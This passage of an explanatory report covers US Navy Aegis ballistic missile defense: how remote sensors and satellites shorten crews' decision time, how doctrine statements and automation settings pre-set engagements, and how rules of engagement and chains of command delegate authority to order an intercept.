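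Commanders can use an early track to intercept farther away, defend a larger area or keep time for a second shot, instead of deliberating longer. The Missile Defense Agency promotes those benefits in its fact sheets alongside "critical reaction time". For the 1,500-kilometer missile, a commander with forward radar who wants time for a second shot has 105 seconds to decide on the first, compared with 215 seconds for a single shot without forward radar. A crew with better sensors may therefore have to decide faster than before, in exchange for a better chance of stopping the missile.

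### Newer satellites

Satellites can track missiles from places where radars can't be installed, and they are especially useful against missiles that maneuver. The Missile Defense Agency developed the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS) satellite to follow such missiles.

In a Missile Defense Agency test on March 24, 2025, the Aegis destroyer USS Pinckney detected and tracked a maneuvering hypersonic target off Hawaii and fired a simulated SM-6 at it, according to the agency's *MDA and Navy accomplish next step in Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025). Timothy McRae, the agency's director for strategy, said in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *A Discussion On Missile Defense* that the HBTSS satellite tracked the target and that C2BMC passed the satellite's data to the ship for the simulated shot.

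The agency is more cautious in its own release. It confirms that data from space reached the ship but describes the test as a chance for HBTSS to collect data. Pinckney itself also tracked the target, and no real interceptor had to hit anything. The test supports the claim that the connection works, but it does not show how much earlier the ship could have fired because of it.

McRae said that HBTSS would pass to the Space Force, which would build more satellites of this kind. The Space Force's Space Development Agency is already building a large network in low orbit. GAO explains that a satellite there can watch a given area for only about ten minutes, so many satellites are needed to keep it in view. Each one produces a two-dimensional track of the target's movement across its field of view. Computers on the ground combine tracks from different angles into a three-dimensional one. All of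 this has to happen almost instantly to be useful to a ship.

The Space Development Agency's first operational group, Tranche 1, is to have 126 satellites to relay data, 28 to track missiles and four to demonstrate tracking for missile defense, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Development Agency completes successful launch of First Tranche 1 satellite*. Breaking Defense's *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use* (2026) reported that the agency had put 42 relay satellites into orbit by March 2026 but had not launched any tracking satellites. The laser links meant to connect the satellites were not yet working as a network.

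The agency paused launches to fix hardware and software faults, then launched 21 more relay satellites in July, according to Federal News Network's *SDA resumes satellite launches after months-long pause* (2026). It had also struggled to connect the earlier satellites to their ground stations and realized it would need more stations, DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following tech issues* (2026) reported. By August, the director said checks on the new satellites were going much faster (Defense Daily's *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster After Slow Start*).

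The agency expects Tranche 1 to enter early use in 2027. It plans to reach full capability later, with a third tranche that begins launching in 2029, but GAO warned in January 2026 that the agency was overestimating how ready some of the technology was. The government is still expanding the program and in July ordered 36 more missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). In 2026, though, crews probably still got early firing-quality tracks mostly from radars on land or on other ships.

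Less is publicly known about the current state of C2BMC. McRae's account shows it was carrying satellite data to an Aegis ship in 2025, and the Missile Defense Agency treats it as the standard connection between regional sensors and weapons. Neither McRae nor Lockheed Martin said how many seconds it adds between a sensor's measurement and the track on the ship's display.

### Links, shared errors and false alarms

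A ship that depends on remote sensors also depends on the connection to them. Anderson's slides list several satellite communication paths in order of priority, with automatic switching if one fails. In the slides, this redundancy is a requirement, but eliminating all single points of failure is a goal for designers to weigh against others. Data links do fail at sea, as they did aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024.

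The consequences of a link failure depend on when it happens and how the crew is using the link. If a cue disappears, the ship's radar can keep searching near the last reported position. During launch on remote, the ship can still complete the intercept if its radar finds the target in time. During engage on remote, losing the link stops updates to both the interceptor and the crew's display. The computer can project the last track forward for a while, but the projection's error grows every second.

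Under the 2011 warning instruction, ground stations had to report an outage immediately if it lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than two minutes. The baseline crew has 100 seconds to decide, so an outage could last for the entire decision and still fall below that reporting threshold.

Shared data also makes agreement less informative. Suppose the satellite and the ship's radar each produce a false missile track in one case out of a hundred, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong together only once in 10,000 cases. If the ship and headquarters both display the satellite's track, they will agree every time, and both will be wrong once in a hundred cases. An officer who calls headquarters to confirm the track may just hear the same error repeated.

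The warning instruction lists several errors that could spread this way. A ground station might report one missile as two by giving it two track numbers, or assign a missile to the wrong category. The station then had to send a cancellation or correction over the network and explain it on the voice conference. This could work well if someone caught the error quickly, but every ship that had received the first message would have to notice the second during an engagement lasting a few minutes.

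False alarms result partly from a deliberate choice. Hayes explains that for an attack on North America, the instruction requires warning to be as free of error as possible, and the system checks for confirmation from both infrared satellites and radar. A mistake could contribute to a nuclear war. For shorter-range missiles overseas, regional commanders adopted "assured" warning, the instruction's term, and accepted "the increased likelihood of false event reports" to get the fastest possible report.

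The procedures followed the same priority. To prevent accidental messages, an operator in peacetime had to take two separate actions to release a warning, but in a crisis the site commander could reduce this to one. Failing to report a real missile counted as a mission failure, while a false report led to a cancellation. Operators therefore had good reason to send a doubtful warning and correct it later.

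This is sensible for most people who receive the warnings. The instruction describes the warnings' main use as passive defense, such as taking shelter, and people lose little by sheltering for a few minutes if no missile arrives. For an Aegis crew, a false warning takes up radar energy and attention that the crew may need for real aircraft or missiles. A false warning alone should not lead to an SM-3 launch, because the crew still needs a firing-quality track.

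The protection that requirement gives depends on where the track comes from. If a satellite mistakes another heat source for a missile, a forward radar or the ship's own radar will normally find nothing there. But if satellites supply both the warning and the firing track, as they could once the new constellation is working, the same fault might affect both. The crew would have its track earlier, but could not check it against a separate sensor unless a radar also found the target before the deadline to fire.

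## Engagement rules loaded into the ship's computer before a threat appears

A crew with 100 seconds to decide can use that time better if people have settled some questions before a missile is launched. The ship's officers record some of the answers as doctrine statements, the if-then rules that the Command and Decision computer applies to tracks. Headquarters staffs settle other questions, such as where to station the ship and how many interceptors it should fire at each missile.

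In most of the military, "doctrine" means general guidance on how to fight, which people read and interpret, but on an Aegis ship it also means entries in a computer. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, refers to operators inserting doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

### What a doctrine statement does

The Navy keeps its real statements secret, but an invented one for defense against cruise missiles might read like this:

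If a track

- is within 20 nautical miles of the ship,
- is below 500 feet and faster than 400 knots,
- is on course to pass within 2 nautical miles of the ship, and
- has no friendly label,

then label it hostile, prepare two SM-2 missiles and wait for an operator to fire.

Each condition screens out something the crew does not want to shoot. An airliner at cruising altitude is too high, a helicopter is too slow, and a jet flying past the ship is on the wrong course. A cruise missile flying at 550 knots would meet all four conditions and be a little over two minutes away.

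The computer can test only the track and its labels. If a friendly fighter with a broken transponder, the device that answers radio identification queries, were returning low and fast toward the ship, it would meet the same four conditions, and the computer would prepare two missiles for it.

Many statements do not control firing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), list three kinds that only sort tracks. One sends identification queries to everything in a chosen area. Another labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile based on their position, speed, course and replies. A third, the drop-track statement, removes false tracks, such as those caused by weather, from the operators' displays. If badly written, it could do as much harm as a bad firing rule by hiding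 a real missile, which operators would then be unlikely to respond to.

### The four settings

The last line of the invented statement tells the computer to wait for an operator. Officers can choose among four settings that determine how much of the work the computer does. The fullest public description is in *Army of None*, a 2018 book by Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the department's policy on autonomous weapons. He visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch.

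| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Shows the track and carries out the operators' commands | Pick the target, work through the firing solution and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Finish the preparation, decide and fire |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Take a deliberate action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Picks out tracks that meet the criteria and fires at them | Nothing, but a person can step in to stop it |

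The most important difference among the four settings is that under Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that meets the criteria unless someone at the consoles intervenes, while under the other three it fires only if someone acts.

Kahn and colleagues describe Auto SM differently and do not list Semi-Auto. In their account, the computer identifies threatening targets and notifies the operators, who then engage manually. The operator may therefore receive only a warning and still have most of the preparation to do, whereas in Scharre's description the computer has largely prepared the shot.

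The two accounts may differ less than they appear to. "Manually engage" could mean only that a person has to press the button. Kahn and colleagues were also matching Aegis with the Army's Patriot system, setting by setting, and may have simplified their description of Aegis to make it fit. Scharre is probably more reliable on how Semi-Auto and Auto SM differ, since he watched a team use each setting, but he does not list which steps the computer takes over in each. The disagreement affects how many seconds pass between a decision and a launch, but in both accounts a person has to act before an Auto SM shot.

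Officers choose a setting for each statement, so a ship can use several settings at once. Scharre gives the example of Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may give less warning. The captain can then reduce human involvement against cruise missiles, where a delay could lose the ship, without also reducing it against aircraft, where a mistake could kill airline passengers.

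Galluch thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. He worried about a crew that is also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting small boats when cruise missiles arrive from several directions. Only ten or twelve people are on watch, and they can miss a missile.

### From draft to activation

Work on the statements begins months before a ship deploys. A doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, considers the ship's likely missions, the region and the intelligence about it. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may need different statements from one bound for the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles fly differently. The board recommends a set, and the captain approves it.

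The crew then groups the statements into packages. Non-saturation packages are for times when operators can examine each threat. Saturation packages are for attacks with more threats than the operators can handle. Galluch described having a saturation package that a single button would activate. Auto-Special belongs mainly in saturation packages.

Statements can interact, so the crew has to test them together as well as individually. Suppose one statement labels any unknown aircraft from a certain direction as hostile, and another fires at hostile aircraft within 30 miles. Together they would shoot at a stray cargo plane, which neither would do alone, because the first supplies the label that the second needs. Galluch said his crews checked how the statements overlapped and what their combined effect would be.

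When the ship reaches its patrol region, the crew tests the doctrine again in its real surroundings to find out whether anything nearby in peacetime would cause the ship to fire. Land, waves and rain can create radar clutter and interrupt tracks, and the environment also affects the choice of missile doctrine, according to a passage reproduced by CIMSEC, a naval affairs website.

The crew can test the statements safely because the fire inhibit switch, which is operated by a key, physically cuts the firing circuit. When the key is out, or is in and the switch shows red, no voltage can reach the missiles, whatever command the computer sends. When an operator turns the key and the light goes green, the weapons can fire. During a test, the crew leaves the switch red, activates the statements and watches which tracks the computer tries to engage.

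Such a test can reveal a rule that would fire at the local ferry helicopter. It is much less likely to reveal one that would fire at something rare, which would have to appear during the test. If one flight in a thousand would trigger a rule by mistake and the crew watches 200 flights, they have only about an 18 percent chance of seeing the mistake. The crew can add simulated tracks, but only for situations that someone has thought of.

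Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, though Scharre reports that the captain can delegate this authority to the tactical action officer on watch if the delegation is in writing as part of official orders. Permission to fire is separate and depends on the rules of engagement and the chain of command.

Ships normally sail with no weapons doctrine active. Galluch was comfortable spending months that way in the Gulf, as long as the doctrine statements were tested and ready, since a crew can activate them in seconds. If a missile arrives without warning while the captain is asleep, the tactical action officer can activate a package immediately only if the captain has already delegated that authority in writing. Otherwise the watch has to wake the captain or fight manually.

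The switch gives the crew a further safeguard even under Auto-Special. In the demonstration at Dahlgren, the team kept the key on red until it wanted to fire. Turning the key takes a second or two, which matters little to a crew with 100 seconds. But the switch covers all of the ship's weapons, so turning it green to fire at one missile also removes the physical block on any other active Auto-Special statement.

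### Whether the SM-3 works this way

Nearly all public information about the four settings concerns defense against aircraft and cruise missiles. It is less clear how crews use the settings against ballistic missiles, where the target is often a city far from the ship and the ship may carry only a few suitable interceptors.

Officers could write such a rule. Swicker describes a 1990s war game in which commanders automatically classed a ballistic missile as hostile if it came from a designated enemy country, was heading for the defended area and belonged to that country's known forces. The ship's computer already estimates where a missile came from and where it will land, so at least the first two criteria would be easy to write as conditions on a track.

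Crews may also use doctrine statements for the SM-3. The Missile Defense Agency wrote that USS Lake Erie "used LOR doctrine" (launch on remote) to launch in the February 2013 test, when the ship fired on satellite data. This could mean a statement in the computer or a procedure the crew followed. The agency did not name the setting.

No public source shows whether a crew has ever fired an SM-3 under Auto-Special, in a test or in combat, or whether the Navy allows it. The most relevant rules are probably secret. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), a manual shared by the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force, covers planning for ballistic missile defense, but its appendices are on a classified network.

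Before the SM-3 entered service, Swicker argued that the speed and destructive power of ballistic missiles called for "very rapid, if not automatic, engagement". He thought mistaken identity was a smaller danger than in air defense, because defenders need not worry about incoming friendly ballistic missiles. The SM-3 also cannot hit an airliner, since it intercepts targets only in space.

This is a good answer to the worst error in air defense, shooting down the wrong aircraft, but it does not address the risk of wasting interceptors. Under an automatic rule, the ship could fire at a false track or at a real missile that will fall into the sea. A rule could include the predicted landing point as a condition, but early in the flight that prediction may be too uncertain to distinguish a port from the water beside it.

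The timing also does not usually require Auto-Special. In the baseline case the crew has 100 seconds, and pressing a button takes very few of them. Automatic fire would help more in a large salvo, or against a short-range missile aimed at the ship, where a late track might leave 15 seconds. Against that short-range missile, though, the crew would be firing the SM-6.

### What headquarters decides in advance

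For ballistic missiles, people outside the ship make some of the most important advance decisions. They choose what to defend, where to put the ships and how to divide the interceptors among them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) calls for centralized planning and decentralized execution. Staffs first list what the commander would like to protect (the critical asset list), then what the available forces will protect (the defended asset list).

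The commander approves the defended asset list as part of a particular war plan. Under Army doctrine, a board led by the deputy air defense commander recommends changes to the list (Boxx and Schuyler, 2015). In *The Case for the Joint Theater Air Missile Defense Board*, Boxx and Schuyler wanted a broader board that included allies and could meet daily in a crisis.

Staffs can rank places by scoring them. *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005), a Naval Postgraduate School study, uses four factors from the air defense planning of the time: how essential a place is (c), how exposed it is (v), how hard it would be to restore (r) and how likely the enemy is to attack it (h). Each factor gets a score from about 1 to 10, and the value of the place is ln(c × v × r × h) + 1.

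In their Korean example, Seoul scores 4, 8, 5 and 9, for a value of 8.3. Osan, an air base south of the city, scores 10, 8, 9 and 10, for a value of 9.9. The scores are invented, but they show how much depends on the planner's judgment. The air base outranks the capital because someone scored it higher on every factor except exposure, where the two are equal. In the war game Swicker describes, commanders put national capitals first, other large population centers second and military targets third.

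The next decision is where to station the ships. Captain Jeff Kline worked on the study after retiring from the Navy. As a Sixth Fleet officer, he had planned defenses for southern Europe against missiles from Libya. He recalls in the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Faculty, Students Develop Strategic Missile Defense Tool* that he and his colleagues marked by hand overlapping coverage areas on a chart of the Mediterranean.

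By 2005 the military had software for this. One Navy system went through the places on the list in order of priority, trying every combination of launch site, missile type, ship position and number of interceptors for each one before moving to the next. Brown and colleagues objected that this method could produce a poor overall plan and that it ignored how an enemy would react to seeing the ships.

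The Joint Defender program is designed for an enemy who can see the defenses and will attack where they are weakest. For each possible arrangement of the defenses, it finds the attack that would do the most damage, then picks the arrangement for which that damage is smallest. The expected damage from one missile is the value of its target, times the chance that the missile would destroy it, times the chance that the interceptors fail.

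In an invented case that shows the difference, an air base is worth 10 and a port is worth 8. The enemy has one missile, which always destroys its target unless the single defending ship stops it.

| Ship's position | Chance of saving the base | Chance of saving the port | Expected loss if the enemy attacks the base | Expected loss if the enemy attacks the port |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near the base | 90% | 20% | 1.0 | 6.4 |
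| Between the two | 60% | 60% | 4.0 | 3.2 |

A planner who gives priority to the most valuable place, the base, puts the ship near it. An enemy who sees the ship there attacks the port, causing an expected loss of 6.4. If the ship is between the base and the port, the worst expected loss is 4. But if the planner can hide the ship and expects an attack on the base, it is much better to put the ship near the base.

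The Naval Postgraduate School reports that US European Command staff used Joint Defender in a study of Europe's defense that strengthened the case for Aegis Ashore. The Navy was also building the program into a command system meant for use by 2025. How much fleets rely on it now is not public.

The position a planning program rates best may be impractical for a ship. Brown and colleagues let planners rule out positions within 100 nautical miles of the North Korean coast, to keep ships clear of shore-based anti-ship missiles. Swicker lists shallow water, shipping lanes, fishing grounds and fuel as further constraints. He calculated that after a 1,000-mile dash at 25 knots, a destroyer could patrol at 13 knots for just under three days before its fuel fell to half. Its radar also needed a few hours of maintenance in every 72, so he recommended sending ships in pairs where possible.

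The ship's position also affects the crew's decision time. In the baseline case, if a staff officer moves the patrol area 100 kilometers farther from the intercept point to protect a second city, the captain has half as much time to defend the first.

Planners also decide in advance how freely crews should use their interceptors. Suppose a ship has ten interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting, the middle of the range Brown and colleagues assumed in their example. Two fired at the same missile have a 96 percent chance of stopping it if their failures are independent.

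| Attack | Interceptors per missile | Missiles stopped on average | Interceptors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 missiles | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 missiles | 2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 10 missiles | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 missiles | 2, at only half of them | 4.8 | 0 |

Firing in pairs against five missiles uses five more interceptors to stop 0.8 more missiles on average. This may be worth it if the warheads could be nuclear, or if a second attack is unlikely. Firing in pairs is a bad choice against ten missiles. The benefit is also smaller than in the table if both interceptors rely on the same faulty track, because then both will probably miss.

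Several ships may be able to reach the same missile. Boxx and Schuyler describe plans that name a primary shooter for each defended place, with a backup and sometimes a third shooter. Swicker wanted plans to specify what each unit would do after a miss, so that no ship would fire merely because it did not know whether another would. Williams says naval staffs should prepare and send out guidance on planned responses and criteria for releasing and firing weapons, among other things.

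Joint Defender assigns interceptors to possible attacks beforehand, but Brown and colleagues note that in a real engagement the defender would see the attack before assigning interceptors. The crew or its commander can therefore depart from the plan if the enemy fires more missiles than expected, provided someone has time to work out a better allocation.

### Whose intentions the rules express

Scharre argues that Aegis doctrine captures the captain's intent, because a captain who activates a doctrine statement has made the decision in advance and the computer only carries it out. This is convincing for cases the captain foresaw. If a captain approves a rule against low, fast missiles, watches the crew test it and activates it when an attack is likely, a shot at such a missile is what the captain wanted.

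The argument is weaker when the conditions fit something nobody had in mind. The friendly fighter with the broken transponder meets every condition in the invented cruise missile statement. If the statement were set to Auto-Special, the ship would fire at the fighter, even though the captain never meant to shoot down a friendly aircraft. One could reply that the captain knew no rule is perfect and accepted some risk of error by activating this one. That is reasonable if the captain knew roughly how large the risk was, but less so if the error came from two statements interacting in a way the board had missed.

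A rule can also fail by leaving something out. Suppose a ballistic missile statement covers only places on the defended asset list, and thousands of refugees have camped 10 kilometers outside a listed air base since the commander approved the list. The computer would not recommend firing at a missile headed for the camp, although the captain would probably want to stop it. An operator could still engage manually, but only if they noticed the missile and knew the camp was there.

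For ballistic missiles, "the captain's intent" also overstates the captain's role. The captain approves the ship's statements, but the theater commander approves the list of places to defend, and headquarters staffs assign the patrol area and may set the number of interceptors per target. If the ship holds fire because a town is not on the list, it is mainly carrying out a decision made at headquarters, perhaps months earlier by someone who has since changed jobs.

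## Who may order an intercept, and how that authority is delegated in advance

An Aegis ship with a firing-quality track, a loaded launcher and a green light on the fire inhibit switch is technically ready to fire, but its crew still needs permission. That permission comes from people, through rules and a chain of command, and a crew with 100 seconds to decide has little time to ask for it.

American doctrine divides permission to intercept into separate powers. Identification authority is the power to label a track friendly or hostile. Commit authority is the power to order a unit to prepare an engagement, and engagement authority is the power to order it to fire on the target. A captain who has only commit authority can assign an interceptor to a missile and work out the launch time, but must wait for someone else's order to fire. In their 2017 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat preparing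 and firing as two decisions even when one commander holds both powers. A newer edition came out in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, so some details may have changed.

### Rules of engagement and self-defense

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when American forces may start or continue fighting, and within what limits. The defense secretary approves a standing set for all forces. Commanders can add to it for a particular mission or ask the secretary for special rules. For example, the rules may forbid a fighter pilot from firing across a border or at an aircraft too far away to see.

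The real rules for missile defense are secret, but Swicker reprints a set from a 1990s war game about defending southern Europe. Commanders in the game could intercept a ballistic missile that threatened their own forces, their own country or a designated friendly one, or that was headed for a third country. But only the president and the defense secretary could authorize attacks on forces inside the enemy's borders. A destroyer could therefore have been free to fire an SM-3 at a missile while needing their approval to fire a Tomahawk at the truck that launched it.

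A unit's commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against an attack or a clear intention to attack, and needs no special permission to do so. Joint doctrine extends this to defending other American forces nearby and anyone else named in the mission's rules. The U.S. Air Force cautions that self-defense may or may not include defending others, and that special instructions normally specify whether it does.

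A captain whose own ship is the target can therefore fire at once. In the usual SM-3 engagement, though, the incoming missile is heading for a place hundreds of kilometers away, often in another country, and the ship is in no danger, so the captain needs permission that covers defending that place.

Swicker points out that the best moment for a first shot can come before anyone knows exactly where the missile will land, so advance permission that covers one country but not its neighbor may be impossible to apply that early.

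Swicker proposes making the defensive rules permissive. He suggests that the United States could declare, by analogy with the law against piracy, that it will shoot down ballistic missiles over the high seas or in space, whoever they are aimed at. By his account, about 70 percent of the likely paths between probable attackers and targets crossed international waters. The analogy is weak because piracy law concerns private violence, and these missiles would normally belong to governments. He also considers the right of collective self-defense in the United Nations Charter, which is a firmer basis if the country under attack has asked for help. Whatever the legal basis, a crew can fire sooner if its permission does not depend on the missile's exact target.

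### Hold, tight and free

Within the rules of engagement, commanders use weapons control orders to adjust how freely units may fire in a particular area and period. The table assumes that neither target threatens the ship, that the rules of engagement cover the city and that the captain has engagement authority.

| Order | What a unit may fire at | Unidentified aircraft | Hostile missile headed for an ally's city |
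| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons hold | Only targets it must stop in self-defense or that higher authority orders it to engage | No | Only if ordered |
| Weapons tight | Targets it has identified as hostile | No | Yes |
| Weapons free | Anything it has not positively identified as friendly | Yes | Yes |

Weapons tight is the normal state. A commander can apply different orders to aircraft and ballistic missiles, such as holding fire on aircraft to protect airliners while letting ships engage hostile missiles. The difference between weapons tight and weapons free probably matters less for ballistic missiles. If the rules class every missile from a certain country as hostile, as they did in the war game under certain conditions, those missiles already meet the stricter test for weapons tight.

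American forces generally pass these orders by voice and text chat, not over the data link that carries tracks. A crew could therefore have an excellent track on its displays but have missed the order that allows it to fire.

### From the president to the ship

The president and the defense secretary are at the top of the chain of command. Below them, a combatant commander directs American forces in a region, as the head of Central Command does in the Middle East. That officer may run an operation personally or appoint a subordinate to do it. Whoever runs the operation is the joint force commander and holds engagement authority for it.

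The joint force commander normally delegates the authority to order an intercept to an area air defense commander, who coordinates all the services' defenses against aircraft and missiles. This officer usually also commands the air forces, so a destroyer captain's permission to fire may come from an Air Force general on land. In a large theater, the authority may pass through regional and sector commanders, some of them aboard ships, before it reaches the captain.

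The captain also answers to a Navy chain of command. The Navy normally keeps control of its ships because they have other missions. In a carrier strike group, one officer coordinates air and missile defense for all the ships and may delegate ballistic missile defense to a separate commander. One superior may therefore decide where the ship goes while another decides what it may shoot at. If the Navy sends the ship to escort a carrier, the air defense commander may lose the only ship that could cover a particular city.

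A missile that crosses from one region to another involves two combatant commanders. One fired from Iran at Romania would start in Central Command's region and land in European Command's. The commander whose region is under attack normally takes the lead, and the other provides support. The Joint Chiefs warn that a supporting unit may still receive conflicting tasks and recommend training and rehearsals to reduce the problem.

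### Asking first, or firing unless forbidden

To make this long chain fast enough, doctrine calls for centralized planning and decentralized execution. Headquarters prepares one plan for the whole theater, and units carry it out without seeking approval for every step.

A unit's freedom depends on the mode of control. Under centralized control, it must ask permission to fire at each track. Under decentralized control, headquarters watches and intervenes only when necessary, for example to stop two units from firing at the same target. A unit that loses all communications operates autonomously, and its commander takes full responsibility under the existing rules and the last orders received.

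The Navy favors command by negation, in which a subordinate acts without asking permission and a superior steps in only to forbid. Suppose asking permission takes 80 seconds: 20 to reach the right officer, 20 to explain the situation, 30 for the officer to decide and 10 to send the answer back. The baseline crew would have only 20 of its 100 seconds left for everything else. Under command by negation, the captain can announce the intention to fire and keep preparing. If the crew launches 60 seconds after it gets the track, headquarters has had most of that minute to object without delaying the ship.

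The two methods also fail differently if the link breaks or the officer at headquarters is busy with another missile. Centralized control prevents the shot, at least until the captain can treat the ship as cut off, while command by negation lets it go ahead. The superior has real control only if they can see the same track, have enough time to understand it and can reach the ship. If the captain has also set a doctrine statement to fire automatically, a launch could follow without anyone at either level actively approving it.

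A veto may also come too late. An order to "cease engagement" stops the crew from firing again at that target but lets missiles already in flight continue. The emergency order "hold fire" also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight, if that is technically possible.

Doctrine tends to favor giving the ship authority to engage ballistic missiles. The Joint Chiefs advise delegating engagement authority to the "lowest practical level" because the timelines are so short. In their example, individual missile units hold it for ballistic missiles, while a sector commander or someone higher keeps it for enemy aircraft. But in the same manual, they advise a control center to retain the authority if it can manage the battle adequately. Whoever delegates the authority must therefore use considerable judgment in deciding which level is practical.

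### The gap in July 2009

North Korea exposed a gap in these arrangements when it launched seven ballistic missiles over the weekend of July 4, 2009. The United States had a clear policy on who could release interceptors against a missile headed for its own territory, but no clear policy for shorter-range missiles aimed at other countries. The North Korean missiles fell into the sea, but according to Williams they prompted much discussion between the defense secretary and the combatant commanders.

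If one of the seven missiles had been flying toward a Japanese city 1,000 kilometers from the launch site, a well-placed American destroyer might have had about 100 seconds to fire. Its captain could have spent that time finding out who had the authority to order an intercept. The captain might have claimed self-defense on behalf of American troops stationed near the city, but would have had to work out that argument during the engagement.

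The Navy's senior officer then told the Naval Air and Missile Defense Command to work with fleet commanders on a better command system. In February 2010, the Navy told the Joint Chiefs that it wanted centralized planning, decentralized execution and command by negation, with a maritime commander keeping control of the ships. Williams wrote in 2011 that this briefing and two Navy publications formed the basis of the guidance for Aegis missile defense.

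Williams wrote that, depending on the situation, short timelines may require the ship's captain to hold engagement authority, or strategic considerations may keep it at the highest level. He was more certain that communications were limiting the Navy's choices. A commander who wants to approve each shot needs a communications link that works every time. Without one, the captain must have the authority beforehand, or the ship may be unable to use its interceptors.

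Williams had helped persuade the Navy to take on ballistic missile defense in the early 1990s and was a defense consultant when he wrote. His publisher, the Heritage Foundation, advocates missile defense, and its assessment of American programs, *Missile Defense* (Dodge, 2024), calls it critical to national security. These ties are a reason for caution about his case for giving the Navy more control and better interceptors. His account of the gap is more believable, because it is embarrassing for a supporter to report that the United States had deployed interceptors before settling who could order their use. But his seems to be the only public account of it.

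By 2017 the gap had closed in written doctrine, though not necessarily in practice. The Joint Chiefs' manual gives the joint force commander authority over engagements within the theater, subject to the rules of engagement, and allows the commander to delegate it to lower levels of command.

### Why senior leaders may keep the authority

Giving the captain engagement authority saves time but lets a relatively junior officer take an action with international consequences. The Joint Chiefs allow a commander to delegate the power to prepare engagements while keeping the power to fire, so that a lower-level command does not escalate a conflict by accident. An SM-3 hits an unmanned object in space, but firing it could still draw the United States into a war between two other countries.

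Swicker compares the captain to naval officers in the age of sail, who had to act for their government because they could not consult it. A modern captain can usually talk to headquarters but may not have time to wait for an answer. Holding fire is also risky, because if the missile destroys an allied city, the pressure to retaliate will probably be much greater than if a ship had stopped it.

The intercept may also happen over a country that is not involved in the conflict. Debris, a failed interceptor or even chemical or nuclear material could fall there, and Swicker asks whether the world would blame the attacker or the uninvited defender. He thinks intercepts in space reduce this danger, because much of the wreckage would break up and burn as it fell. A captain cannot discuss the remaining risk with those countries during an engagement, but governments can do so before a crisis.

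Scarce interceptors are another reason for central control. An area commander can track how many remain across the whole force, while a captain may fire at a missile that another ship was better placed to stop. But senior leaders may not use interceptors sparingly either. In a 1995 war game that Swicker describes, American leaders directed the defense of an ally's cities, and the ships used up all their long-range interceptors. He would rather conserve interceptors through good planning than through central approval of each shot. He also warns that leaders in Washington could use modern communications to bypass intermediate commanders and direct a single ship.

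The hardest launches to judge may be those that are not attacks. North Korea announced its April 2009 launch as a "communications satellite", according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Defense of Japan 2009*. Hensley and colleagues note that the Unha-3 rocket that put a North Korean satellite into orbit in December 2012 was a variant of the Taepo Dong-2 intercontinental missile.

Such a rocket can briefly look like an attack on a country it will only fly over. While its motors burn, the point where it would land if they stopped moves forward along its path, so the computer may briefly predict an impact in Japan if the rocket is heading over it. An officer who relies on that prediction might order an intercept of a satellite launch, but waiting to see whether the motors keep burning leaves less time to decide. The United Nations bars North Korea from these launches because it regards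 them as tests of ballistic missile technology (Taipei Times, 2023), but a banned launch is not necessarily an attack.

Senior leaders can address many of these concerns by setting conditions in advance instead of approving each shot. They could let a captain fire at any missile from a named country that is predicted to hit a listed place, but require a call to headquarters before the ship fires over neutral territory or uses its last four interceptors. The Joint Chiefs require the area air defense commander to specify such conditions and limits when delegating engagement authority. The level of command that holds this authority can differ by type of target and change during an operation.

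A commander can keep the authority in peacetime, when a launch is more likely to be a test, and delegate it when war seems close. The danger is delegating too late. Swicker expected the standing peacetime rules to still be in force when the first missiles arrived, because an enemy can launch them with little warning.

### How homeland defense differs

The Joint Chiefs use a separate term, weapons release authority, for the authority to fire the large interceptors in Alaska and California that defend American territory. It originates with the president, and Hensley and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the president had delegated it to US Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending North America. Strategic Command, which coordinated missile defense planning worldwide, could not order these interceptors to fire.

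Authority to order an intercept is delegated in advance even to a homeland commander, who may be able to wait several minutes longer than a ship's captain. Those minutes might be enough to reach the president, but the defense does not have to depend on doing so.

This delegation is also easier to write than one for Aegis ships. Northern Command defends its own country, so the right of national self-defense clearly applies, and the interceptors are at fixed bases on American soil. An Aegis ship may defend several countries from waters near several others, alongside allies with their own rules.

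A destroyer near Japan might have to follow both arrangements during one North Korean attack. It could send its track of a long-range missile to the homeland defense system, and Northern Command would decide whether to fire. At the same time, the ship's captain could fire at a shorter-range missile under authority from the regional commander. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the procedures for the two missions differ significantly and recommend that commanders and units rehearse them together.

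### Japan and NATO

Japan's defense minister can authorize intercepts in advance by ordering what the government calls destruction measures. In 2014 the minister ordered Japanese forces to destroy North Korean missiles "if any are launched and threaten to fall within Japanese territory", according to a Kyodo report carried by Business Recorder. He avoided announcing the order so as not to disturb talks with North Korea, according to Japanese media reports cited in Kelly and Mallard's *Japan will strike any North Korean missile deemed dangerous*. Under such an order, the head of the Joint Operations Command directs the defense, as Japan's Ministry of Defense explains in *Integrated Air and Missile Defense*.

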